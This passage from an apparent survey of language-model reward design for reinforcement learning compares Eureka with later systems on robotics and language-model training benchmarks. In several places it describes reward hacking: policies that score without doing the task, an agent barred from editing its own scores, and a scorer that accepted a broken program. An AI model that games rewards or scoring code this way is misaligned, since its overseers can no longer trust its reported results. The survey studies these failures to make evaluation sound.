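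For most of these viewers, then, a higher fitness score didn't mean better running. The ordinary search could not have found this out, because it compared policies only by speed. It did follow the task description, which asked for the humanoid to run as fast as possible, but the students cared about something that neither the description nor the fitness function mentioned. The evidence comes from one pair of runners and one conversation, so the study doesn't show how often such a preference would appear on other tasks.

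The other fitness functions have gaps that aren't a matter of taste. In the kettle task, the hands must pour water into a bucket, but the fitness function only checks whether the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, so a policy that holds the kettle there without tipping it would get a full score. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can refine a reward but can't define what good performance is.

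*REvolve* (2024) goes further and argues that anyone who can write a good fitness function could write a good reward just as easily. This is doubtful on Eureka's benchmark, where most of the fitness functions are one-line tests of success, and training on them directly worked less well than training on Eureka's rewards. The objection is stronger for a task such as driving, where even a simple test of whether the agent did well is hard to write.

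## What later systems changed in Eureka's loop

Eureka carries only one program from each round into the next, so a poor batch can push a good reward out of the prompt. The language model is not shown how the agent moves, and it gets feedback on a reward only after a full training run. Researchers have since changed each of these parts. Most compared their system with Eureka on Isaac Gym or Bi-DexHands tasks, giving both systems the same newer language model and a similar number of training runs.

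### Keeping more of the search history

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, organized the search as a tree. Each node holds a reward program, a short description of the idea behind it, the fitness of its agent and a summary of training. Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, picks the node to extend. It starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

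q + λ [√(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + v]

Here q is a score between 0 and 1 based on the best fitness found in the child's branch. The search has visited the parent N times and the child n times. The last term, v, is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. It helps early in hard tasks, when nearly every reward scores zero and fitness can't distinguish between them.

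The weight λ shrinks during the search. Suppose the search has visited a parent 11 times, ten times through a child with q = 1 and once through a child with q = 0.5. Leaving out v, the children's values are 1.35 and 1.61 when λ is 0.5, so the search picks the less-visited child. When λ is 0.1, the values are 1.07 and 0.72, so it picks the child with the higher q.

The language model then writes new rewards from the chosen node under five different prompts:

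- change the structure of the reward, for example by adding a term
- change only its weights
- combine it with high-scoring rewards from elsewhere in the tree
- review the chain of revisions that led to it, and continue from there
- write something structurally different from rewards on other branches

*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a simpler record, a pool of the five best rewards from any round. From the second round on, the same language model writes rewards under three sets of instructions. As the Explorer, it gets two rewards from the pool and must write one that differs from both. As the Guardian, it makes small stabilizing changes to the best reward, such as rescaling a term. As the Evolver, it combines the best reward with another from the pool. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 rewards in the second round and none in the fifth, while the Guardian and Evolver go from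 two rewards each to eight each.

On a task with a simulated robot hand, the Explorer's rewards scored 4.9 on average, the Guardian's 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7. The Explorer's scores also varied most. The model evidently followed its instructions, but these averages don't show which role matters most, because the search keeps only the best rewards.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, stored parts of rewards instead of whole programs. A module is a named piece of code with a description and a list of inputs, and a reward is a weighted sum of modules:

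R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K

In each round, the language model plans changes to three copies of the module pool. It can add, delete, modify or completely rewrite a module. After training, the system discards any copy whose agent falls too far below the best score so far. It merges the modules of the remaining copies, keeping the better version when two share a name. If it discards all three copies, it returns to the previous pool.

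The weights combine the language model's assessment with the correlation between each module's reward and the agent's performance during training, allowing for a delay. This correlation can credit the wrong module. For example, a reward for staying alive will rise as an agent improves, whatever caused the improvement.

### One task behind most of the gains

The papers on all three systems report large gains over Eureka on Isaac Gym, using the normalized score where 0 matches training on the fitness function and 1 matches training on the human-written reward. The last two columns leave out the cabinet-opening task and are calculated from the papers' per-task scores.

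| System | Language model | Eureka | New system | Eureka, no cabinet | New system, no cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.68 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| R²E | Qwen3-Max | 1.46 | 2.49 | 1.13 | 1.36 |
| MLREF | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.14 | 3.29 | 1.64 | 1.56 |

The cabinet task dominates the newer averages because the human reward does badly on it. In Gao and colleagues' results, that reward scores 0.11 and the fitness function alone scores 0.04. The normalized score divides by the difference, 0.07, so every extra 0.1 on the cabinet task adds about 1.4 to its normalized score. The newer averages also lack the cap of 3 that Ma and colleagues put on each task's score.

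Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent and R²E still beat Eureka, but by less than in the headline figures. RF-Agent's lead also shrinks from 0.42 to 0.15 with the stronger language model, which leaves less room for a better search method to improve results. MLREF's lead disappears when the cabinet task is excluded. Its reported 25.2% improvement is over RF-Agent, the best baseline on these tasks, and about nine tenths of it comes from the cabinet, which MLREF's agents open almost every time.

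On ten Bi-DexHands tasks, MLREF averaged a success rate of 0.708 and Eureka 0.664, but Eureka had the best score on five tasks and MLREF on two. Liu and colleagues also removed the module pool, so that the language model wrote whole rewards again, and tested the result on three tasks. The score fell by 73% on stacking blocks and 8% on the ant, and didn't change on twisting off a bottle cap. On the block task even the full system varied widely between training runs (0.313 ± 0.244), so this is weak evidence for the pool. Removing the step in which the language model reflects on the task and the training results had a larger effect, lowering the score on all three tasks.

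### Watching what the agent does

Reward reflection consists of numbers, so two agents that fail in different ways can look the same to the language model. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 watch videos of the agents instead. Their system, RDA, splits an instruction into subtasks. After each policy is trained, GPT-5 watches several attempts, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. RDA uses the average score as the fitness for selecting the best reward, and the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

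In one task, a humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. One early policy moved the package to the target every time by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 scored the hand-placement subtask 0.5 and described the hand contact as weak. It then multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the contact of whichever hand was touching less, so pushing without both hands earned nothing for forward motion. With a separate bonus for hand contact instead, the agent could still have earned most of its reward by pushing with its torso. Over the next rounds, the policy's rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, while Eureka's policy, which threw the package, got 0.28.

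| Benchmark | Measure | RDA | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, 12 tabletop tasks | follows the instruction | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| ManiSkill, 12 tabletop tasks | success rate | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| HumanoidBench, 4 whole-body tasks | follows the instruction | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| HumanoidBench, 4 whole-body tasks | success rate | 0.42 | slightly higher |

GPT-4.1 rated how well the instruction was followed, also from videos. RDA therefore selected its rewards on a measure very close to the one in the test, while Eureka selected on success. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 come from the same company and may make similar errors. Even so, the videos seem to add information that the numbers lack. When Lee and colleagues added video analysis to a version of Eureka that continued training from the best earlier policy, the rating on two tasks rose from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83.

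RDA has trouble when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept discouraging the agent from throwing it.

### Letting the language model run the search

Although its designers call RDA an agent, it repeats the same steps in the same order every round, and its only choice about what to test is in writing the next batch. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, gave the agent more control over the search. They first examined RF-Agent-style tree search and found that it wastes most of its evidence. Across seven Bi-DexHands tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best score nor appeared in a later prompt.

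ARBO gives a language-model agent a folder containing every reward tried so far, with its score, the training curve of each term and any error message. The agent also keeps notes on what went wrong and what to try next. In each round, it uses command-line tools to read the files it chooses, then submits a new batch of rewards. It can't edit the scores or start an evaluation itself, which prevents one form of reward hacking.

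A fixed schedule still controls one decision, whether the agent improves the best reward or starts afresh. It switches to fresh starts after several rounds without progress. Li and colleagues added the schedule because an agent left to choose may stick with its current best reward.

With the MiniMax-M2.7 model and 128 candidates per task, ARBO reached an average success rate of 0.918 on ten Bi-DexHands tasks, 16% higher than Eureka, which came second with 0.792. The 29.9% lead reported in the paper's abstract is over the average of five rival systems. ARBO improved most on Eureka in grasping and placing an object (0.984 against 0.527) and stacking blocks (0.812 against 0.529). These are the best scores found during each search, and the highest of 128 noisy scores tends to be too high for every method.

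In the same experiment, Eureka scored higher than RF-Agent (0.707), REvolve (0.655) and two other systems, but RF-Agent beats Eureka in the RF-Agent and R²E papers. Each paper's own system ranks first on average, and the order of the rest changes with the language model, the budget and who set up the baselines.

ARBO's advantage also depended on the task. On traffic light control, where the agent gets feedback on delays at every step, all the methods performed about the same. On power grid control, the task with the sparsest feedback, ARBO scored nearly three times the average of its rivals, most of which completed none of the test scenarios. Using a language model without step-by-step reasoning gave almost no gain, and using a standard coding agent without ARBO's framework lost most of the gain on the power grid.

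### Testing rewards cheaply before training

All these systems still train a policy for nearly every reward they consider. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, tried to reject bad rewards earlier. Their robot has to cross a room in which up to 20 simulated people are walking, and the search tests rewards in three increasingly expensive ways:

1. *Recorded journeys.* The system has 100 recorded scenes with ten different robot journeys in each. It ranks the journeys by simple rules that put success before progress and progress before avoiding collisions. It then ranks them again by the total reward that the candidate would have paid. The correlation between the rankings is the candidate's score. No policy is trained, so ten generations of evolution take only minutes of processor time each.
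2. *Small policies.* Each of the eight surviving rewards trains a small policy for 8,000 steps. The language model reads the results and revises the reward, for 16 rounds.
3. *Full training.* The eight rewards go through three rounds of training and revision at 10 million steps per policy, or 24 full runs in all.

Among people who changed their goals along the way, the robot reached its destination in 93.2% of episodes, compared with 86.7% using Eureka's reward and 89.4% using the hand-written reward. All three used the same network, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B wrote the generated rewards.

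Most of the improvement came from the small policies. After the recorded journeys alone, the success rate was 90.1%, barely above that of the hand-written reward. The small policies raised it to 92.9%, and full training added another 0.3 points. Full training also cut collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% but raised the share of episodes that ran out of time from 1.4% to 2.3%.

The method works only if a reward that does well in a test using little compute also does well in one using more. Zhao and colleagues point out that the scores have similar distributions at each stage. This is weak evidence, because the distributions can match even if individual rewards change rank.

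Selecting rewards with low-compute tests also biases the search toward what those tests measure. EvoNav's rules for ranking recorded journeys count collisions but not time spent in people's predicted paths. The robot with EvoNav's reward spent 7.7% of its time in those paths, compared with 4.2% for the hand-written reward.

### Does evolution help?

Each of these systems revises its earlier rewards, which takes more computation per attempt than asking for a new reward from scratch. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, across 600 runs of three systems that evolve programs. A revised program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while a fresh one took 4,000 to 6,000, because the prompt for a revision includes the current program and part of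 the search history. Papers usually compare the two methods at equal numbers of programs, which gives evolution about six times the computation.

With the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on a geometry problem about placing points, the margin was 23–28%. The largest advantage in the original comparison, a factor of five on scheduling transactions, disappeared when Oved and colleagues reran the programs. The winning program had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scoring code had accepted it.

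The data don't include reward design. Three of the five tasks are problems in computer systems and two are in mathematics, and checking a program for these tasks takes little enough compute to do 8,000 times per combination. The comparison also somewhat favours sampling, since evolution was still improving when the token budget ran out.

Token costs matter much less when every candidate needs a training run. Suppose writing a fresh reward costs one unit, revising a reward costs six, and a training run costs 100. Writing a reward and training a policy on it then costs 106 units with evolution and 101 without, a difference of 5%. Li and colleagues likewise count candidates, because policy training costs far more than anything else in their search. The fair control for reward evolution is therefore independent sampling with the same number of training runs.

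Ma and colleagues ran a small version of that control when they found that 32 first attempts did worse than two rounds of 16. R²E offers more evidence, because Chang and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of rewards per round:

| Search | Total rewards | Ant | Robot hand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.6 | 0.39 |
| 5 rounds of 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.1 | 0.60 |
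| 5 rounds of 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.9 | 0.75 |
| 3 rounds of 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 0.65 |

Five rounds of 8 attempts beat three rounds of 16 on all three tasks with fewer training runs, so building on earlier results seems to help. But luck in the search itself could explain some of the differences, and the table has no row for 80 independent attempts, the number in R²E's full search.

The other ablations mostly compare one kind of guided search with another. Gao and colleagues replaced their rule for choosing nodes with simpler ones, and each replacement did much worse on at least one of three tasks. ARBO comes closer to comparing guided with unguided search. Its ablations include a version that starts afresh in every round, although the agent can still read the earlier results. That version matched the full system on traffic lights. On the power grid, Li and colleagues single out a different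 version, which only refined its best reward, as having lost most of the gain.

### Failures in sparse tasks, and the effect of the prompt

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied why a language model's rewards go wrong. They used nine grid puzzles, such as fetching a key to open a door, and four continuous-control tasks. PPO agents trained under five conditions:

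- the task's own reward only
- one reward written by Claude Haiku 4.5 in a single attempt
- the same model revising its reward up to three times, after short test runs
- a hand-written reward
- a standard bonus for unfamiliar observations

Two kinds of failure recurred in the single attempts. One was reward flooding, where the agent collects so much shaping reward that finishing the task hardly matters, as with the dithering agent in the corridor. The other occurred when the model misinterpreted the environment's code or what its variables mean. Shaping too weak to guide the agent was rarer and harder to identify.

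The revising system checks for signs of these failures. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the system warns the model that the agent may be collecting reward without finishing the task. On a larger version of the door puzzle, agents succeeded 97.6% of the time with revised rewards and 2.3% with no shaping. On a harder puzzle with a corridor, revision raised success from 31.2% after a single attempt to 86.7%, though results varied widely between seeds. Shaping didn't help in a small room with lava, where agents did best on the task's own reward (64.4%) and rewards from a single attempt lowered success to 38.2%.

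In controls run by Wang and colleagues, the model did much worse when they gave it only the performance numbers and asked it to try again. But it recovered much of the gain when they gave it a fixed list of typical failures, without saying which one had occurred. The revising system had therefore benefited from a more informative prompt as well as from feedback.

They then gave the single attempt the same environment description and warnings as the revising system, and compared the two on two puzzles with Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effect of revision differed by puzzle and model, and none of the six comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for testing six at once. A control that used four calls on a population of rewards, with the same number of training episodes, was also competitive.

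Sampling several rewards makes sense on a task like the door puzzle, where most of the variation came from which reward the model wrote. The standard deviation across rewards was 47.5 percentage points, while training the same reward again changed the result by only 0.3 points. The diagnosis was less useful for simulated running and hopping, which have no yes-or-no measure of success, and the system wrongly flagged rewards that were working.

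The study covers small tasks and short searches, so it doesn't show how much revision helps with two robot hands. But it suggests that the later systems' gains over Eureka could come from their instructions to the language model. RF-Agent, R²E and MLREF changed the search, but they also gave the model longer, more specific instructions than Eureka's single improvement prompt. Testing Eureka with the same instructions would separate the two effects.

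## Human judges and physical robots as the outer score

With few exceptions, the systems so far choose rewards by a score computed in simulation. The score may leave out something people care about, as when most students preferred the slower of Eureka's two runners. The simulated physics may also be wrong, so a policy that scores well can fail on a real robot. Some researchers have therefore used people as judges, and others have tested the results on physical robots.

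### REvolve: people compare videos

*REvolve*, from Örebro University in Sweden, replaces the fitness formula with people's choices between videos. It uses three simulated tasks in which good behaviour is hard to define: driving a car through a neighbourhood, running with a humanoid body and opening a door with a robot hand.

In each generation, GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward programs and the system trains a policy on each. Ten people then each watch 20 pairs of 30-to-40-second clips showing different policies, and for each pair they pick the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for aspects of the behaviour that were good or needed work, and a template turns the ticks into sentences for GPT-4.

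Every reward starts with an Elo rating of 1,500. After each comparison, a reward's rating changes by

32 × (result − E)

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and E is the chance of winning that the Elo formula from Capture the Flag predicts. If two new rewards meet, the winner rises to 1,516 and the loser falls to 1,484. A second win would add only 14.5 points to the winner, while a win for the loser would add 17.5 to its rating. Judges also compare policies from different generations. Marks out of ten would be harder to use here, because judges would have to adjust their scale as the driving improved.

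REvolve divides its rewards among 13 groups, called islands, and occasionally moves a reward from one island to another. To make a new reward, it picks an island and then one or two parents from it, favouring high ratings both times. Half the time, GPT-4 mutates one parent by changing a single component. Otherwise, it combines the best components of two parents (crossover). The new reward joins its island only if its rating is at least the island's average. Unlike Eureka, REvolve can therefore keep developing rewards that aren't yet the best.

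In one example, judges approved of a car's lane keeping and speed but not its steering. GPT-4 changed the bonus for smooth driving from exp(−s/0.1) to exp(−(s/0.1)²), leaving out a scaling constant, where s measures how much the last four steering actions varied. At s = 0.05 the bonus rises from 0.61 to 0.78, and at s = 0.2 it falls from 0.14 to 0.02. Small corrections therefore reduce the bonus less than before, and erratic steering reduces it more. The researchers' own fitness formula for driving covers speed, distance from the route and collisions, but not steering, so a search using it would not have directly rewarded this change.

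### What the judges added

The researchers ran both REvolve and Eureka with human judges, and again with a hand-written fitness formula and automatic training statistics. A new group of judges then compared the best policies:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,586 | – | – |
| REvolve with judges | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| Eureka with judges | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
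| REvolve, automatic | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

Using human judges raised Eureka's rating by 79 to 123 points and REvolve's by 46 to 72. When both systems used judges, REvolve's search rated 29 to 76 points higher than Eureka's, enough to win about 54% to 61% of direct comparisons. The human driver's 11-point lead over REvolve is too small to mean much, since a single comparison between equally rated opponents moves a rating by 16 points.

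Surprisingly, selecting rewards by people's preferences also produced higher scores on the automatic search's fitness formula than selecting by that formula itself. REvolve's best driving reward scored 0.84 with judges and 0.81 without, and its best humanoid ran at 5.67 instead of 4.71. The researchers suggest that the automatic feedback for the humanoid and the hand was too limited, while the judges' comments covered more. The comments may therefore have helped as much as the ratings, but no experiment tested them separately. The researchers also ran only two random seeds because training took so much compute.

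REvolve's search has a less consistent record without human judges. Chang and colleagues reran it this way on six Isaac Gym tasks and report an average normalized score of 1.85, against 1.46 for Eureka. Most of that lead comes from the cabinet task. On the other five, the averages calculated from their results are 1.19 for REvolve and 1.13 for Eureka. In the ARBO experiments, REvolve scored below Eureka.

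### What the judges could not see

REvolve also trained new cars on the winning rewards in two unfamiliar environments. In the one with heavy traffic, its car lasted 135 steps out of 1,000 on average, while the human driver always finished. Anyone watching the whole drive would have seen the difference, but the fitness formula gave the car 0.68 and the human 0.75, apparently because it mostly scores speed and position at each moment and not how long the car survives.

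Judges can't see mistakes in the code, however. The speed term in the best driving reward printed in *REvolve* appears to have the wrong sign. It is 0.24 at 9.75 metres per second, the middle of the target range of 9 to 10.5, but 1.76 anywhere outside that range. The program then caps the total at 1, so a car that avoids collisions at 7 metres per second gets the maximum reward wherever it is on the road and however it steers. At the target speed, it would get the maximum only by staying very close to the route.

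The trained car nevertheless drove well enough to win, perhaps because avoiding collisions requires staying on the road. As with AutoRL's driving reward, nothing in the search would reject the program until a car exploited the mistake.

### DrEureka: from simulation to a walking robot

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, applied Eureka's search to physical robots. Their main test used the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, which had to walk at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track. The method has three steps:

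1. *Reward.* GPT-4 writes and revises rewards as in Eureka. The fitness is how closely the simulated robot matches the target speed.
2. *Physics limits.* The system runs the resulting policy in simulation, changing one physical setting at a time, such as friction or the robot's mass. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits for that setting.
3. *Randomized training.* GPT-4 sees the limits, chooses which settings to vary and writes 16 sets of narrower ranges. The system trains a new policy on each set, using the same reward.

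The third step is a form of domain randomization, which means training under many versions of the physics so that the policy doesn't depend on one version being right. The limits for friction, for example, were 0 and 10, and GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5 in one set. For bounciness it used only the lower half of the range, with the explanation that the task didn't involve bouncing.

Eureka's original prompt doesn't mention safety. In simulation, a robot can often get a higher score by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms. Adding these terms afterwards would require engineers to choose the weights by hand, and terms that are too large make the robot overcautious. Ma and colleagues instead told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot and asked for steady movement, an upright torso about 0.34 metres high, smooth leg motion and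 joints that stay within their limits.

| Training setup | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Distance on the robot (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions, fixed physics | 1.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety instructions, fixed physics | 1.70 | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Safety instructions, randomized physics, average of 16 | – | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Safety instructions, randomized physics, best of 16 | – | 1.83 | 5.00 |
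| Human-written reward and ranges | – | 1.32 | 4.17 |

A search that selected only on simulated speed would have chosen the faster policy, which couldn't walk at all on the real robot.

That policy's reward did penalize abrupt actions and rotation, but it added these penalties to the speed term, so the robot could make up for them by matching the target speed. With the safety instructions, GPT-4 instead multiplied terms for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. A torso 10 centimetres too low cuts the whole reward by 39%, and a joint outside its limits reduces it to zero. The comparison uses one final reward from each prompt, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

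Without the physics limits, GPT-4's ranges produced jerky, dangerous behaviour in 15 of 16 policies, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. Training on the full limits instead of GPT-4's narrower ranges gave a speed of 1.43 metres per second.

Ma and colleagues tested all 16 policies on the robot because each had trained under different physics, which made their simulated scores hard to compare. The best-of-16 result is somewhat inflated because they used the same robot tests to pick the best policy and to measure it, but the average policy was still about 26% faster than the human-designed setup. Two older optimizers, which used results from the real robot to choose the next physics ranges, reached only 1.46 and 1.28 metres per second within the same limits. They took 10 and 20 hours, compared with 3 for DrEureka.

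The researchers also had a robot hand turn a cube for 20 seconds. The human-designed setup turned it by 3.24 radians, about half a turn. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 and the best reached 9.39, but on average they dropped the cube after 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy never did.

In a third task, for which nobody had written a reward, the four-legged robot had to balance on a yoga ball. The simulator treats the ball as rigid, so the researchers told GPT-4 that the real one was hollow and bouncy. In the lab, the robot stayed on the real ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, on a leash held level so that it wouldn't support the robot's weight.

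### Text2Touch: a hand that feels what it holds

Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, used an Allegro Hand, a four-fingered robot hand, with touch sensors that record how the fingertips deform. The hand has to rotate an object about each of three axes without resting it on the palm, with the palm facing up or down. The researchers compared rewards written by language models with the human-written reward from AnyRotate, an earlier system for the same task. The work had three stages:

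1. *Search in simulation.* Five language models wrote 2,000 rewards under four kinds of prompt. Each reward trained a policy for 150 million steps, about one fiftieth of the 8 billion steps in full training. The researchers then fully trained the best reward for each model and prompt. These "teacher" policies had information that a real hand lacks, such as the object's exact position and speed.
2. *Copying.* A "student" policy learned to imitate each model's best teacher using only touch and the positions and velocities of the hand's joints.
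3. *Real hand.* The researchers ran three of the five students and the human baseline on the physical hand, with ten household objects and no further training.

Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the language model writes. In this task, no model wrote a reward that worked until the prompt let it set the size of both the success bonus and a penalty for failure.

| Reward written by | Teacher in simulation: rotations | Teacher in simulation: seconds held | Real hand: rotations | Real hand: seconds held |
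|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.92 | 27.2 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 24.4 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 24.1 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 22.9 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

Attempts lasted at most 30 seconds. In simulation, the human-written reward gave the steadiest grip and DeepSeek-R1's reward gave the least steady, but this order was exactly reversed on the real hand. DeepSeek-R1's policy also rotated objects the most on the real hand, although it was the weakest of the three machine-designed policies in simulation.

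Field and colleagues think that the simulator's rigid contacts make touch signals abrupt, so fast policies learn to react to tiny changes. This sensitivity sometimes makes the policies drop objects in simulation, but real sensors give smoother signals, which let the hand detect a slip early and adjust its grip. The researchers didn't test this hypothesis separately.

The advantage also varied with the direction of rotation. With the palm down, DeepSeek-R1's policy made 1.78 rotations about one axis, versus 0.67 for the baseline. With the palm up, the baseline slightly outperformed all three on the same axis. The paper gives these real-world averages without a measure of spread, so the small differences may be noise.

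### What each judgement costs

| System | One judgement | Number of judgements | When it affects the search | Fault it caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve | a person compares two clips | 1,400 over seven generations | every generation | jerky steering, which the formula ignored |
| DrEureka | a robot walks a 5-metre track | 16 policies, with repeated runs | after the reward search | a policy that walked only in simulation |
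| Text2Touch | a real hand turns an object for up to 30 seconds | four policies, each with ten objects in six setups | after the reward search | a wrong ranking of how steadily policies hold objects |

Training REvolve's driving policies takes far more time than collecting its human feedback, which Chang and colleagues call costly. Watching 1,400 pairs of 35-second clips takes about 27 hours in total if the clips run one after the other. Training takes about 50 hours per generation on 16 GPUs, or 350 hours for seven generations. Adding judges would therefore take little extra time compared with training, and more comparisons would make the ratings less noisy.

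Hardware tests are much harder to put inside the loop. Testing one Text2Touch policy on every object and setup takes up to half an hour on the robot hand, even with a single attempt each, and someone has to replace every object the hand drops. At that rate, testing 2,000 rewards would take up to 1,000 hours. Each reward would also need full training and a student policy first, because the short runs don't produce a policy that can run on the hand. Poor policies can also damage a robot, as the motor shutdowns in DrEureka suggest.

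Neither DrEureka nor Text2Touch gave its language model hardware results to use in revising the reward. Physical tests could rule out a finished policy, but GPT-4 couldn't use them to work out which reward term to change. REvolve's human judges could influence the next reward, but they saw only simulated behaviour, so any error in the simulator's physics was also in the videos they judged.

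## Searching for rewards to train language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, most simply on questions whose answers a program can check. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats this as a one-step problem in which the language model is the policy and its whole response to a question, including any reasoning, is one action. The reward usually depends on how well the response matches the known answer.

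A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy writes a group of responses, and a response with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − m) / s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of four responses is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question.

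This happens often when a task has many steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes about 12% of its tasks, and all eight attempts in a group of eight fail about 35% of the time. At 70% per step, it completes fewer than one task in a thousand. Rewards for intermediate steps could help, but someone has to decide which steps to reward and by how much.

### DERL: training a model to write rewards

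Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, gave that decision to a small language model, the proposer, which learns from the results of its earlier rewards. In their system, DERL, the proposer has 0.5 billion parameters and the policies have 1.5 or 3 billion. A reward is an arithmetic expression that combines four signals:

| Signal | Multi-step tasks | Mathematics |
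|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 1 if the agent completes the task | 1 if the final answer is correct |
| g₂ | average step score, first third of the attempt | 1 if the answer is in the required box |
| g₃ | average step score, middle third | 1 if the response has markers such as "Step 1" |
| g₄ | average step score, last third | 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the response |

For the step scores, the policy labels each action as exploration, planning or formatting, and a rule checks whether the action fits its label. The proposer can write only signal names, numbers, parentheses and arithmetic operators. People therefore still choose the ingredients, as in AutoRL, but the proposer can combine them in ways that a weighted sum can't. One of its rewards for multi-step tasks was

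g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3

and one for mathematics was g₁ + 0.5g₂ + 0.1(g₃ + g₄). Each outer step works as follows:

1. The proposer writes eight reward programs.
2. The system trains a separate copy of the policy on each program, using GRPO and 80% of the training data.
3. It measures each copy's success rate on the other 20%, the validation split. Programs that fail to run score 0.
4. It updates the proposer with GRPO, using the eight validation scores as the proposer's own rewards.

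The searches took 5 to 16 outer steps, or 40 to 128 inner runs. Cheng and colleagues then trained a new policy on all the training data with the best reward, and tested it on separate questions. DERL treats each inner run as a black box and trains the proposer with the ordinary policy gradient on the text it wrote. Despite its name, it doesn't differentiate through the inner loop, unlike meta-gradient methods.

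In a second version, each outer step continues from the best policy of the previous step instead of restarting from the base model, so the reward changes during training, as in PBT. To get a final policy, the researchers replayed the same sequence of rewards in one new run.

### Results against fixed rewards and random search

In ALFWorld, agents do household tasks, such as putting a watch in a safe, and in ScienceWorld they do elementary-school science tasks. Both environments are text-based. The table gives success rates on kinds of task that were in training and on kinds that were not. RLVMR is an earlier method with hand-designed rewards for intermediate steps.

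| Training reward | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new kinds | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four signals | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| DERL | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL, continuing version | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

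DERL clearly outperforms a reward for task completion alone throughout. On familiar tasks, its standard version's confidence interval overlaps with that of the four-signal average, so the evidence for the search is strongest on new kinds of task. The average is also a weak baseline, because it is untuned and gives task completion only a quarter of the weight. The final DERL policies trained for no longer than the baselines, but DERL also required a search of 40 or more runs.

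The continuing version, which trains the policy on a schedule of rewards, doubled the success rate on familiar ScienceWorld tasks but barely changed it on new kinds. On ALFWorld, it improved the success rate on both.

Gains were smaller in mathematics, where a reward for the correct answer already works well. The researchers trained on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Rewarding correct answers alone gave 82.6% on GSM8K and 58.8% on MATH. Averaging the four signals gave 86.5% on GSM8K but only 55.8% on MATH, while DERL reached 87.0% and 60.2%. When the policy trained on MATH alone, DERL's standard version scored 83.2% on GSM8K, slightly below the 83.9% from a fixed reward for correct answers and format.

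Cheng and colleagues also ran the control that most of the Eureka-style studies lack, a random search with the same number of inner runs. It used the untrained proposer and kept the reward with the best validation score. In another version, GPT-4o wrote the rewards after seeing the previous batch and its scores. All three searches trained 56 policies of 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K:

| Source of the reward | Test accuracy |
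|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 75.8% |
| Average of the four signals | 76.1% |
| Random search | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% |
| DERL | 79.2% |

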